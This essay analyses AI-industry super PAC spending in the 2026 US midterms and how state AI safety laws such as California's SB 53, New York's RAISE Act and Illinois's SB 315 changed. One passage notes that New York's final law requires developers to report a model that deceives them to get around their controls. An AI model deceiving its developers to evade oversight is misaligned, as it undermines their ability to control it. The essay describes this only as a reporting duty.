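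The AI industry's largest spending in a competitive general election was for Darline Graham, a Republican who took over the South Carolina Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

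White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million for this spending and says it also covered Graham's primary runoff. So less money went to the November race than the headlines suggest, though nobody has published the exact split.

Andrews made the spending a campaign issue. She called her opponent "Data Center Darline" on the trail and built a website around the nickname. A group that supports Democratic Senate candidates ran an ad whose narrator said data centres were "bankrolling" the opponent's campaign to avoid regulation. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had the candidates tied at 48 per cent in a state that normally elects Republicans.

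Graham could easily have lost her seat even if the AI industry had spent nothing to support her. She had said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", so Andrews could have used the nickname anyway. Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where White counted $171,000, $81,000 and $810,000 of AI money. Kansas is about as Republican as South Carolina, and $81,000 of advertising did not decide the race there. The South Carolina result does show that $4.8 million wasn't enough to save Graham.

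### Scott Wiener's race for Congress

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, fared better than Bores. He defeated Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi was vacating. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

AI money helped Wiener. In October, Public First Action reportedly spent another $3 million to support him (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Anthropic's terms barred the group from using the company's gifts in elections, so the $3 million should have come from other donors. In all, Wiener had at least $18 million behind him, compared with $5 million for Chan (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*).

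Leading the Future seems not to have campaigned against Wiener, at least in the primary. Its total opposition spending through July was no larger than what it spent against Bores, so it can't have run a serious campaign against Wiener that spring. This is odd if the aim was to punish lawmakers who write AI safety bills, because Wiener wrote SB 1047, the best known of them. He may have looked too strong to beat, having represented San Francisco in the state senate for years, and a failed attack would have made the threat to other lawmakers look weaker. His later bill, SB 53, was also milder than SB 1047, and by autumn the network had seen how much money its attack on Bores had brought to the other side.

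The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* presents Wiener's victory as a promotion for the lawmaker who wrote the state's AI law, but Zhou and Gilman say he won because he had more experience, more money and a head start. Public First's $3 million was at most a sixth of the money on his side, and he would probably have won without it.

The Wiener and Bores races show that writing a strict AI bill doesn't bar a Democrat from Congress. But they make a poor comparison for a legislator deciding whether to sponsor one, because Wiener was a well-known senator running in the city he already represented, while Bores was an assemblymember facing a rival backed by Nadler and Bloomberg.

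### State races

The $79 million covers only congressional races, so it excludes whatever Meta's state committees spent and any state spending by the two main networks. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported in August that super PACs on both sides of the AI regulation dispute were trying to influence state elections as well. State elections matter because states have passed the AI safety laws so far, and because a few hundred thousand dollars has much more effect in a state legislative race than in a U.S. Senate race.

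KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cites political analysts who said that technology-funded super PACs in the state won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe districts. The same pattern appears in congressional races, and in both cases it raises doubt about whether the money achieved anything.

The 12th Assembly district, north of San Francisco, was one of the exceptions. Jackie Elward, a city council member with union support, won even though a super PAC spent nearly $4 million backing her Democratic opponent. Elward made the money a campaign issue, much as Bores and Andrews did, and argued that billionaires should have no say in the race. But two Silicon Valley billionaires, not Meta, funded the super PAC, and rich technology investors have many interests in Sacramento besides AI. The race shows that a local candidate can win despite heavy outside spending,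 but it isn't evidence about AI safety bills.

### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, said after the election that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) splits the races by how close they were. White's *Election results* defines a general election as competitive if independent raters call it a "Toss-up" or say that it only leans to one party.

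Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite. In competitive races it won 10 of 18. White's count differs slightly from Fairshake's, but gives nearly the same overall rate:

(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 91 per cent

If Fairshake had lost every competitive race, its overall win rate would still have been 74 out of 92, or 80 per cent.

Fairshake's results look worse when measured by dollars rather than races, because the large sums go to close races. About half of the $154.5 million in White's tally for Fairshake backed losing candidates. The worst loss was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Fairshake had taken credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but this time he won. White argues that much of Fairshake's power depends on lawmakers' fear of it and that they now have less reason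 to be afraid. That seems right, although members of Congress might still fear facing $64 million in opposition spending, as Brown did.

The AI networks' early win rates, like Fairshake's, don't separate candidates who needed help from those who didn't. By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 primary candidates, of whom 25 had won, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two were still waiting for their elections, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. That is a win rate of 96 per cent in decided races. Public First had taken part in 11 races and lost only Bores's, a win rate of 91 per cent.

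The November general elections are a better test. The table lists the close races for which White or Sataua reported how much one of the two networks had spent.

| Race | Network | Candidate | Amount | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million, with Building the Future | No |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | No |
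| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | $509,000 | No |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Yes |
| Florida 25th district | Public First | For Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | No |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | For Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | $960,000 | No |
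| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Yes |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of four attempts and Public First in two of four, but with so few races that difference means nothing. The candidates' party explains the results much better. The networks backed Republicans six times and only Ricketts won, while both efforts that helped a Democrat succeeded.

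The two networks backed opposing candidates only in Florida, where each supported the party people would least expect. Leading the Future, whose donors include major Trump supporters, backed the Democrat. Public First spent more than three times as much backing the Republican, who lost.

The table slightly understates what both networks may have achieved. Buckhout and Marques received their AI money in primaries and won them, so the spending may have worked as intended. Both then lost the general election in a bad year for Republicans.

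Several other AI groups spent money on the elections. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed Republican Senate candidates in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan, all of whom lost. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, spent $612,000 against Buckhout. In Ohio, according to Rouhandeh, AI-sceptic groups spent more against Senator Jon Husted than against anyone else, and Brown beat him. That counts as a win for the sceptics, but the race also involved other issues and far larger sums.

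White's most widely quoted figures combine cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, so they are not a measure of AI spending alone. She found that these super PACs had spent $250 million, that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side of those races. About $64 million of that $74.7 million was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio race. The AI spending she lists in the nine lost races totals only about $7 million, including the primary money in Alabama.

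### What the advertisements talked about

Even a real win in a close race would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy, because the ads rarely raised it. In the broadest study, done for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against congressional candidates and traced their funding through federal filings. The ads that Koltai reproduces come from Google's public archive of political advertising, which doesn't include broadcast television or leaflets, so the study can't cover everything voters saw.

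The ads often did not mention AI, and a network could run contradictory messages about Trump in the same state. In Texas, Public First's two arms supported Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, with ads aimed at opposite camps, and neither ad mentioned AI.

Reporters covering individual states found much the same thing. In the Texas primaries, American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober through late February, nearly half of the ad spending on his behalf. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that candidates backed by AI super PACs often supported the technology on their own websites, but most of the super PACs' ads did not explicitly mention it. In Illinois, Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to resist Trump.

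Polls showed that AI was unpopular, so the groups had little reason to bring it up. One exception was a Kansas ad in which Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

Some members of Congress owe their seats partly to ads about immigration or Trump, not AI, so neither they nor their opponents can cite those wins as evidence of whether voters want a single national AI rule.

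### The Delaware companies

Voters would have found it difficult to learn who had made these ads. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the FEC about shell companies concerns these payments. Federal law requires a super PAC to name the people and firms it pays. Think Big and American Mission deny wrongdoing and say they have followed campaign finance law.

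The case depends on whether the companies did any work. Political committees often hire a media firm that then pays film crews, designers and television stations, and nobody expects the committee to list all of them. That differs from paying a company that exists only on paper and forwards the money. Registration in Delaware doesn't settle the question, because many ordinary American businesses register there. The timing is more suspicious, since a campaign with $30 million to spend would normally choose firms with a track record. If the complaint is right, the arrangement hides which consultants worked for the network, how much of the money was spent on reaching voters and how much went to fees.

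### Whether the ads could have changed votes

Political scientists have tested campaign persuasion in experiments and found that it has little effect in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign picks voters at random to receive its letters, calls or visits, and researchers later compare their choice of candidate with that of voters the campaign did not contact. The random selection lets researchers attribute any consistent difference between the groups to the campaign.

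Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average persuasive effect in general elections was zero. Most voters know which party they prefer, and a leaflet doesn't change that. The effects were larger in some primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide. In general elections, they found persuasion in two situations. Early contact had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns against candidates with unusually unpopular views also persuaded voters, if they worked hard to find the voters who cared.

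These findings suggest that a well-advised super PAC would have spent most of its money in primaries regardless of AI's popularity, which could explain the 5 per cent figure. An open primary in a safe district effectively chooses the next member of Congress, and advertising is most likely to work there. Sledge instead describes the AI groups' absence from contested general elections as a retreat, and the experts quoted in the article think the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was.

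The research can't explain why Leading the Future then spent millions on general elections in safe seats, where persuasion was unlikely and unnecessary. The most likely reason is goodwill, since a donor who helps a sure winner can hope that the winner will remember the favour. The studies of tobacco and oil money found much the same habit in those older industries.

The findings also fit what happened to Graham. Millions of dollars spent praising her did little to help her, while the "Data Center Darline" attack targeted a position that most people disliked. But the comparison is limited, because most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and doorstep visits, and far fewer tested television, where super PACs spend heavily. An average effect of zero also doesn't rule out a small effect in a particular race, and a small effect would have been enough to change the result in Manhattan.

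### Anger over data centres and the Democratic wave

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their own area, and a CNN poll in September found that more than 75 per cent had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits the public's anger with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

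The ballot measures are the best evidence because they dealt only with data centres. They are not a fair sample of the country, since a town usually holds such a vote only after residents have organised against a project. Still, a result of 40 out of 41 would be hard to explain if only a few activists were opposed.

It is less clear that the anger decided races for Congress. If voters were punishing candidates allied with the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than Republicans backed by Leading the Future. In Sataua's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A general swing against the president's party would produce that result even if voters did not care about AI.

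The two explanations overlap. Rouhandeh's magazine, Newsweek, scored members of Congress from one, for sceptics, to five, for boosters. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The Trump administration had also tied its economic record to the AI boom. A voter furious about a data centre might therefore have voted against any Republican, including one who wanted strict safety rules. Husted, who had once welcomed data centres to Ohio, lost even though he had since sponsored a bill to stop them from raising household electricity bills.

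Rich donors also lost in races that had nothing to do with AI super PACs. According to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026), Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Billionaires did better in California, where a proposed wealth tax was behind in the count the next day. But 2026 was a bad year to be seen as the candidate of the very rich, and Leading the Future's money would have carried that risk whatever industry it came from.

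Voters can oppose data centres without supporting AI safety bills. People who object to a data centre usually worry about electricity prices, water, noise or jobs. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act dealt with none of these, and a company could comply with both while building as many data centres as it liked. Anger over data centres made the AI industry's support embarrassing for candidates, which indirectly helps sponsors of safety bills, but it doesn't mean that voters had heard of the bills.

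### Second thoughts among the donors

Some of the people closest to the industry's political spending had lost faith in it before election day. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". Internal messages obtained by Semafor suggest that he was responding to pressure from employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Employee pressure is an unusual check on political spending. Tobacco executives did not have to worry that their best chemists would leave for a competitor that supported regulation, but OpenAI's researchers can move to Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco.

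A few days later Sam Altman went further and said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The conservative news site Townhall treated this as an admission of failure in Charles (2026), *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Altman had good reasons to say it whether or not it was true. OpenAI was not a donor to Leading the Future, but many people thought it was, and the association was hurting the company. He was also speaking a month before the general election. His remark is better evidence that the spending had become embarrassing than that it had failed to change votes.

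Leading the Future judges itself by a different standard. In July its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Josh Vlasto argued in the CNBC report that it was urgent to get the regulatory structure right while the technology was still young. On this view, a safe seat is a good investment because the member may vote on AI laws for twenty years, and losing in South Carolina is only a disappointment. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether the money changes how these members vote, which can't be tested by counting victories. Most of them said they supported the industry before the money arrived.

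Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Wiener had won, Evans had lost, and Public First's rival had lost the most expensive race of the autumn. But Public First had also lost the most expensive race of the year, in Manhattan, and the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama lost, as did those backed by other groups. Voters who turned against Republicans in November were not choosing between the two AI networks, and most had probably never heard of either.

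## What lawmakers did with AI safety bills after the super PACs appeared

Leading the Future spent money on elections to change the laws legislators passed. When it launched in August 2025, no state had an AI safety law. Less than a year later, California, New York and Illinois each had one, so the threat of its spending did not stop those bills. It could still have weakened them and kept legislators in other states from writing bills at all.

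### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, about a month after Leading the Future and Meta announced their committees. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Employees who warn of catastrophic dangers have some legal protection.

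Wiener carried these ideas over from SB 1047, but left out the shutdown rule and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The deadline for reporting an incident grew from 72 hours to 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, according to the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The maximum penalty fell to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 had tied it to the cost of the computing power used in training, so for a model that cost $1 billion to train:

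SB 1047, first violation: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million

SB 53: $1 million

SB 1047's penalty applied only if a violation caused harm or put public safety at imminent risk, while a company can owe the smaller fine for failing to publish a document.

Some of these cuts probably had nothing to do with the super PACs. After vetoing the earlier bill, Newsom convened a working group on the most advanced AI models, and CSET attributes part of the difference between the two bills to that group's report. A sponsor who needed Newsom's signature had good reason to write a disclosure bill, regardless of any threat from the super PACs.

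The last cuts to SB 53 are harder to explain. In the weeks before it passed, legislators lowered the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed outside audits, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026). Lobbyists had complained to Wiener about earlier drafts, and those weeks overlapped with the launch of the super PACs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the working group's final report had recommended audits, so the group's advice doesn't explain their removal. The request to remove them could have come from a company, the governor's office or legislators trying to secure enough votes. Wiener did not answer a request for records of his office's contacts with the industry, and the legislature withheld its own records under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

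Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. San Francisco Public Press writes that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the law, but that is roughly the company's total for all its California lobbying in 2025.

### Lobbying against New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. Bores had first proposed requiring developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor to check it, and disclose major incidents, and barring them from firing employees who flag risks. The sponsors removed the audits and the whistleblower clause before the final vote, so fear of the super PAC did not cause those cuts. Bores's office believed that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause did.

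New York's governor has unusual power over bills that have passed. She can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and she can offer to sign it in exchange for "chapter amendments", which the legislature then passes as a second bill. Opponents therefore had six months to lobby Governor Hochul. By early August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying campaign for a veto, as Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported. NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the Chamber of Progress also wanted her to reject the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

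The best-documented opponent is the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to state records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included online petitions, social media work and recruiting people to speak up. The group also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which were shown more than 6 million times. It spent between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, some of which supplied a form letter to send to the governor. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities, spent another $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

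These sums are far smaller than the election spending. The American Innovators Network's contracts and advertisements total less than $400,000, and the contracts covered other bills too. Think Big spent about twenty times as much against Bores.

People on both sides also raised money for Hochul, who was running for re-election. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her nearly $250,000, before she had decided whether to sign his bill. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC. Neither event proves that a donor got anything in return.

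### What Hochul changed

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she treated this as her best offer, the legislators refused it, and the talks stalled. The two sides reached a compromise before she signed the bill on 19 December. The legislature then passed the agreed rewrite, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

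The table compares the *Responsible AI safety and education act* as passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, 2025) with the rewrite (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Clause | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Main duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
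| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | Not covered |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Dangerous models | No release or regular use if the risk was unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
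| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft led to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
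| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The most important provision removed was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The June version also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, so the state could have tried to block a release. The final version's enforcement clause includes only fines. The 90 per cent cut in fines mattered less, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue could have paid the original amounts.

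The final version kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed what triggers it. For example, a hacker might steal a model's weights and be able to use them to remove the safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The June version would have required the developer to tell the state within three days if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final version, the developer can wait until somebody is hurt. Gounardes's office told San Francisco Public Press that it had written the original clause to close that loophole in California's law.

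The new law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The newspaper therefore goes slightly too far when it describes the law as little more than a record of past disasters.

The new revenue test excludes some companies from the main duties. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, which was thought to be training very large models without selling anything. But MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

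The sponsors also won provisions that California's law, SB 53, lacks. The new office, which the largest developers must fund, can write further rules on reporting and publication. Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk. Bores argued that these provisions proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Why Hochul wanted California's text

Hochul complained in her signing memo that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That explains some of the rewrite, since lawyers could have argued for years about what counts as an "unreasonable" risk, but not why she wanted fines of $1 million.

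Matching California had its own appeal because companies would face one set of definitions instead of two, and Tech:NYC (2025) praised the final law for that reason. But the industry had good reason to ask for consistency only after California had passed a mild law.

Gounardes said the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the talks, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. He has an interest in blaming the governor for concessions he accepted, but the reported stalemate supports his account, because frightened sponsors would probably have taken her first offer.

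The timing also suggests that the super PAC had a limited role. Leading the Future named Bores as its target on 17 November, before the talks had finished, and nearly all of its spending against him came after the deal. The threat may have added to the pressure on Hochul by showing that the network was prepared to target a Democrat. But her power to veto the bill, the milder legislation she could copy and the lobbyists asking for changes were enough to produce this result without a super PAC.

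### Illinois restores the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, thirteen days after Bores lost his primary. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Otherwise it closely follows the California and New York laws, and its fines of $1 million and $3 million match New York's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

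NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill. They argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the delay until 2028 allows time to develop all three. It also points out that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good or the model is safe. If a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, an auditor has nothing to check.

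That makes the requirement easier for companies to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required a yearly audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI described the spread of matching state laws as "reverse federalism". If enough states copy the same law, companies get a national standard without Congress. A company that mainly objects to following fifty different laws can support that.

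Illinois is strong evidence that the super PACs had not frightened every legislature. It was one of the four states where Leading the Future had planned to start, and its legislators restored a clause that California and New York had dropped. But they had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI developers, which SB 1047's supporters never had. The Illinois vote therefore doesn't show how legislators would treat a bill that both companies opposed, such as one that banned dangerous releases.

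### The federal push to override state laws

Leading the Future's main aim in Washington was a single national rule for AI. After the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, President Trump and his allies tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Republicans dropped it in December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited its defeat to a "widespread and powerful" movement of parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers. Carson also leads Public First, which gave him a second reason to present the outcome as a victory.

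Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which was published in the Federal Register on 16 December and is cited in EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president cannot repeal them by order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act three days after the order was published. She wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

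In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 ban, it would have replaced state safety rules with federal ones. A safety group said the rules did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State lawmakers feared losing their power to regulate (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). House Democrats split between those who wanted to bargain with Republicans and those who wanted much broader regulation, and a leading Democrat undercut the draft within a week (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

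Obernolte and Trahan came back on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three members of each party. It would require companies that invest heavily in AI research to disclose their safety practices and undergo independent assessments. One of the sponsors, Scott Peters of California, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that criticism of the first draft had helped improve the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. AVERI would benefit from more audits, but it had criticized the June draft.

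The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI before the elections except a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

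Democrats will then control Congress, but that doesn't end the push for a national rule. On 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to act. She read the midterms as a vote for AI safeguards, but so few of the advertisements mentioned AI that the results can't support that conclusion. Her bills would have overridden some state laws in return for federal duties, and a Democratic majority might accept a similar trade if the duties were strict enough.

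Leading the Future's donors have not yet got the federal law they wanted. Federal proposals have also become less favorable to them, shifting from a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal safety duties to a narrower override of state laws with independent assessments. New York's law allows for a national standard, since the new state office may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports.

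### Evidence that lawmakers held back

Bores and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity predicted that the money would scare other legislators, but neither named anyone who had dropped a bill. Gounardes's response is better evidence, because he sponsored the same bill as Bores and saw Leading the Future campaign against Bores. In January 2026 he said that "the battle over AI safety is only just beginning" and that he would try to restore what Hochul had removed. But the super PAC did not campaign against Gounardes, who was staying in the state senate. A legislator who plans to run for Congress has more to fear, and little reason to tell a reporter that a super PAC changed her mind.

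In November 2025, the Semafor column *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* suggested that being attacked helps a candidate. Other legislators could also have drawn that conclusion during the seven months before Bores lost.

Counts of AI bills also don't show whether the super PACs changed what lawmakers did with safety bills. MultiState found that state legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, but hardly any of those were AI safety bills. New York alone enacted ten AI-related laws that year, including ones on rental pricing algorithms, digital replicas and advertisements with synthetic performers. Only the RAISE Act regulated the developers of the most powerful models for catastrophic risk. The total could therefore rise even if legislators wrote fewer safety bills. A useful count would include only safety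 bills, compare several years and record how strict each bill was when introduced.

### Why laws can't reveal bills that nobody wrote

Even a careful count of laws would miss most of the effect of a successful threat. In a hypothetical case, 20 legislators in different states want to sponsor an AI safety bill. Without a threat, all 20 do so and three of the bills become law. With a threat, 12 drop the idea and eight go ahead. If those eight are in the states where such bills had the best chance, three still become law, and the count doesn't show that the other 12 legislators gave up.

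The threat of super PAC spending can also weaken a bill before it is introduced. A legislator who expects to be targeted might copy SB 53 without adding a clause on dangerous releases. The public record would show only that the bill was introduced and passed unchanged.

Legislators may have had reasons other than fear of the super PACs for not introducing a bill. A legislator in Ohio might reasonably think that an Ohio copy of California's law would add little, since that law already makes the big developers publish their safety plans. She might be waiting for Congress, or worried that the Justice Department would sue her state. All of these reasons became stronger after August 2025, as did the threat of super PAC spending.

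### A study that could measure deterrence

A researcher could compare legislators who had more to fear from a super PAC with those who had less. The first group would be legislators who faced contested primaries or were likely to run for higher office, and the second would be those in safe seats with no such plans. For each group the researcher would work out what share sponsored an AI safety bill before and after August 2025. In outline:

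effect of the threat = change among exposed legislators − change among safe ones

The second change stands for everything that affected both groups, such as growing public worry about AI or the president's executive order. Here is an invented example with 1,000 exposed legislators and 3,000 safe ones:

| Group | Sponsors before | Sponsors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) | −1 point |
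| Safe | 120 (4%) | 180 (6%) | +2 points |

The estimated effect is −1 − 2 = −3 points, which means that 30 exposed legislators who would otherwise have sponsored a bill did not. The total number of sponsors still rose from 160 to 210, so anyone looking only at the total would conclude that the threat had failed.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the threat. The researcher could check whether they had followed similar trends in earlier years. The researcher could also look at AI bills that the super PACs did not oppose. If exposed legislators stopped sponsoring those too, something other than the threat was probably responsible.

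The researcher would have to sort legislators by their situation before August 2025, because sponsoring a safety bill may itself attract a challenger, and counting that race as a reason for fear would confuse cause and effect. The researcher could then repeat the comparison around 23 June 2026 to see whether Bores's defeat had a separate effect.

A handful of decisions could still change the result, because few legislators sponsor AI safety bills. An exposed legislator might also hand her bill to a colleague in a safe seat. The study would then count her as deterred and her colleague as a new sponsor. This would overstate the loss, since the legislature would still have the bill. Tracking each bill's text across sponsors would catch some of these cases.

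Many legislators would not admit to fear of outside spending if a survey asked them directly. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem with a list experiment. They randomly divide legislators into two groups and ask each person how many items on a list made them hesitate over an AI bill, but not which ones. One group sees three ordinary reasons, such as cost, legal doubts and lack of expert staff, and the other sees the same three plus "outside spending against me". If the first group averages 1.2 reasons and the second 1.5, about 30 per cent of legislators hesitated because of the money. The estimate is imprecise unless hundreds of legislators take part.

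Requests to legislative drafting offices might be the most direct evidence. Legislators commonly ask these offices to write a bill before they introduce it, so the requests include bills that were never introduced. If requests for strict safety bills fell after August 2025, mainly among legislators about to run for Congress, the drop would be hard to explain without the threat of super PAC spending. In states that keep these files confidential, researchers would need the legislators' permission to see them, and legislators who had backed down would have the least reason to give it.

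## How far the comparison with tobacco and oil holds

Without a study of that kind, people who write about the AI industry's money often turn to older industries whose internal records are already public. Some compare election spending and others compare research funding, but evidence for one comparison does little to support the other.

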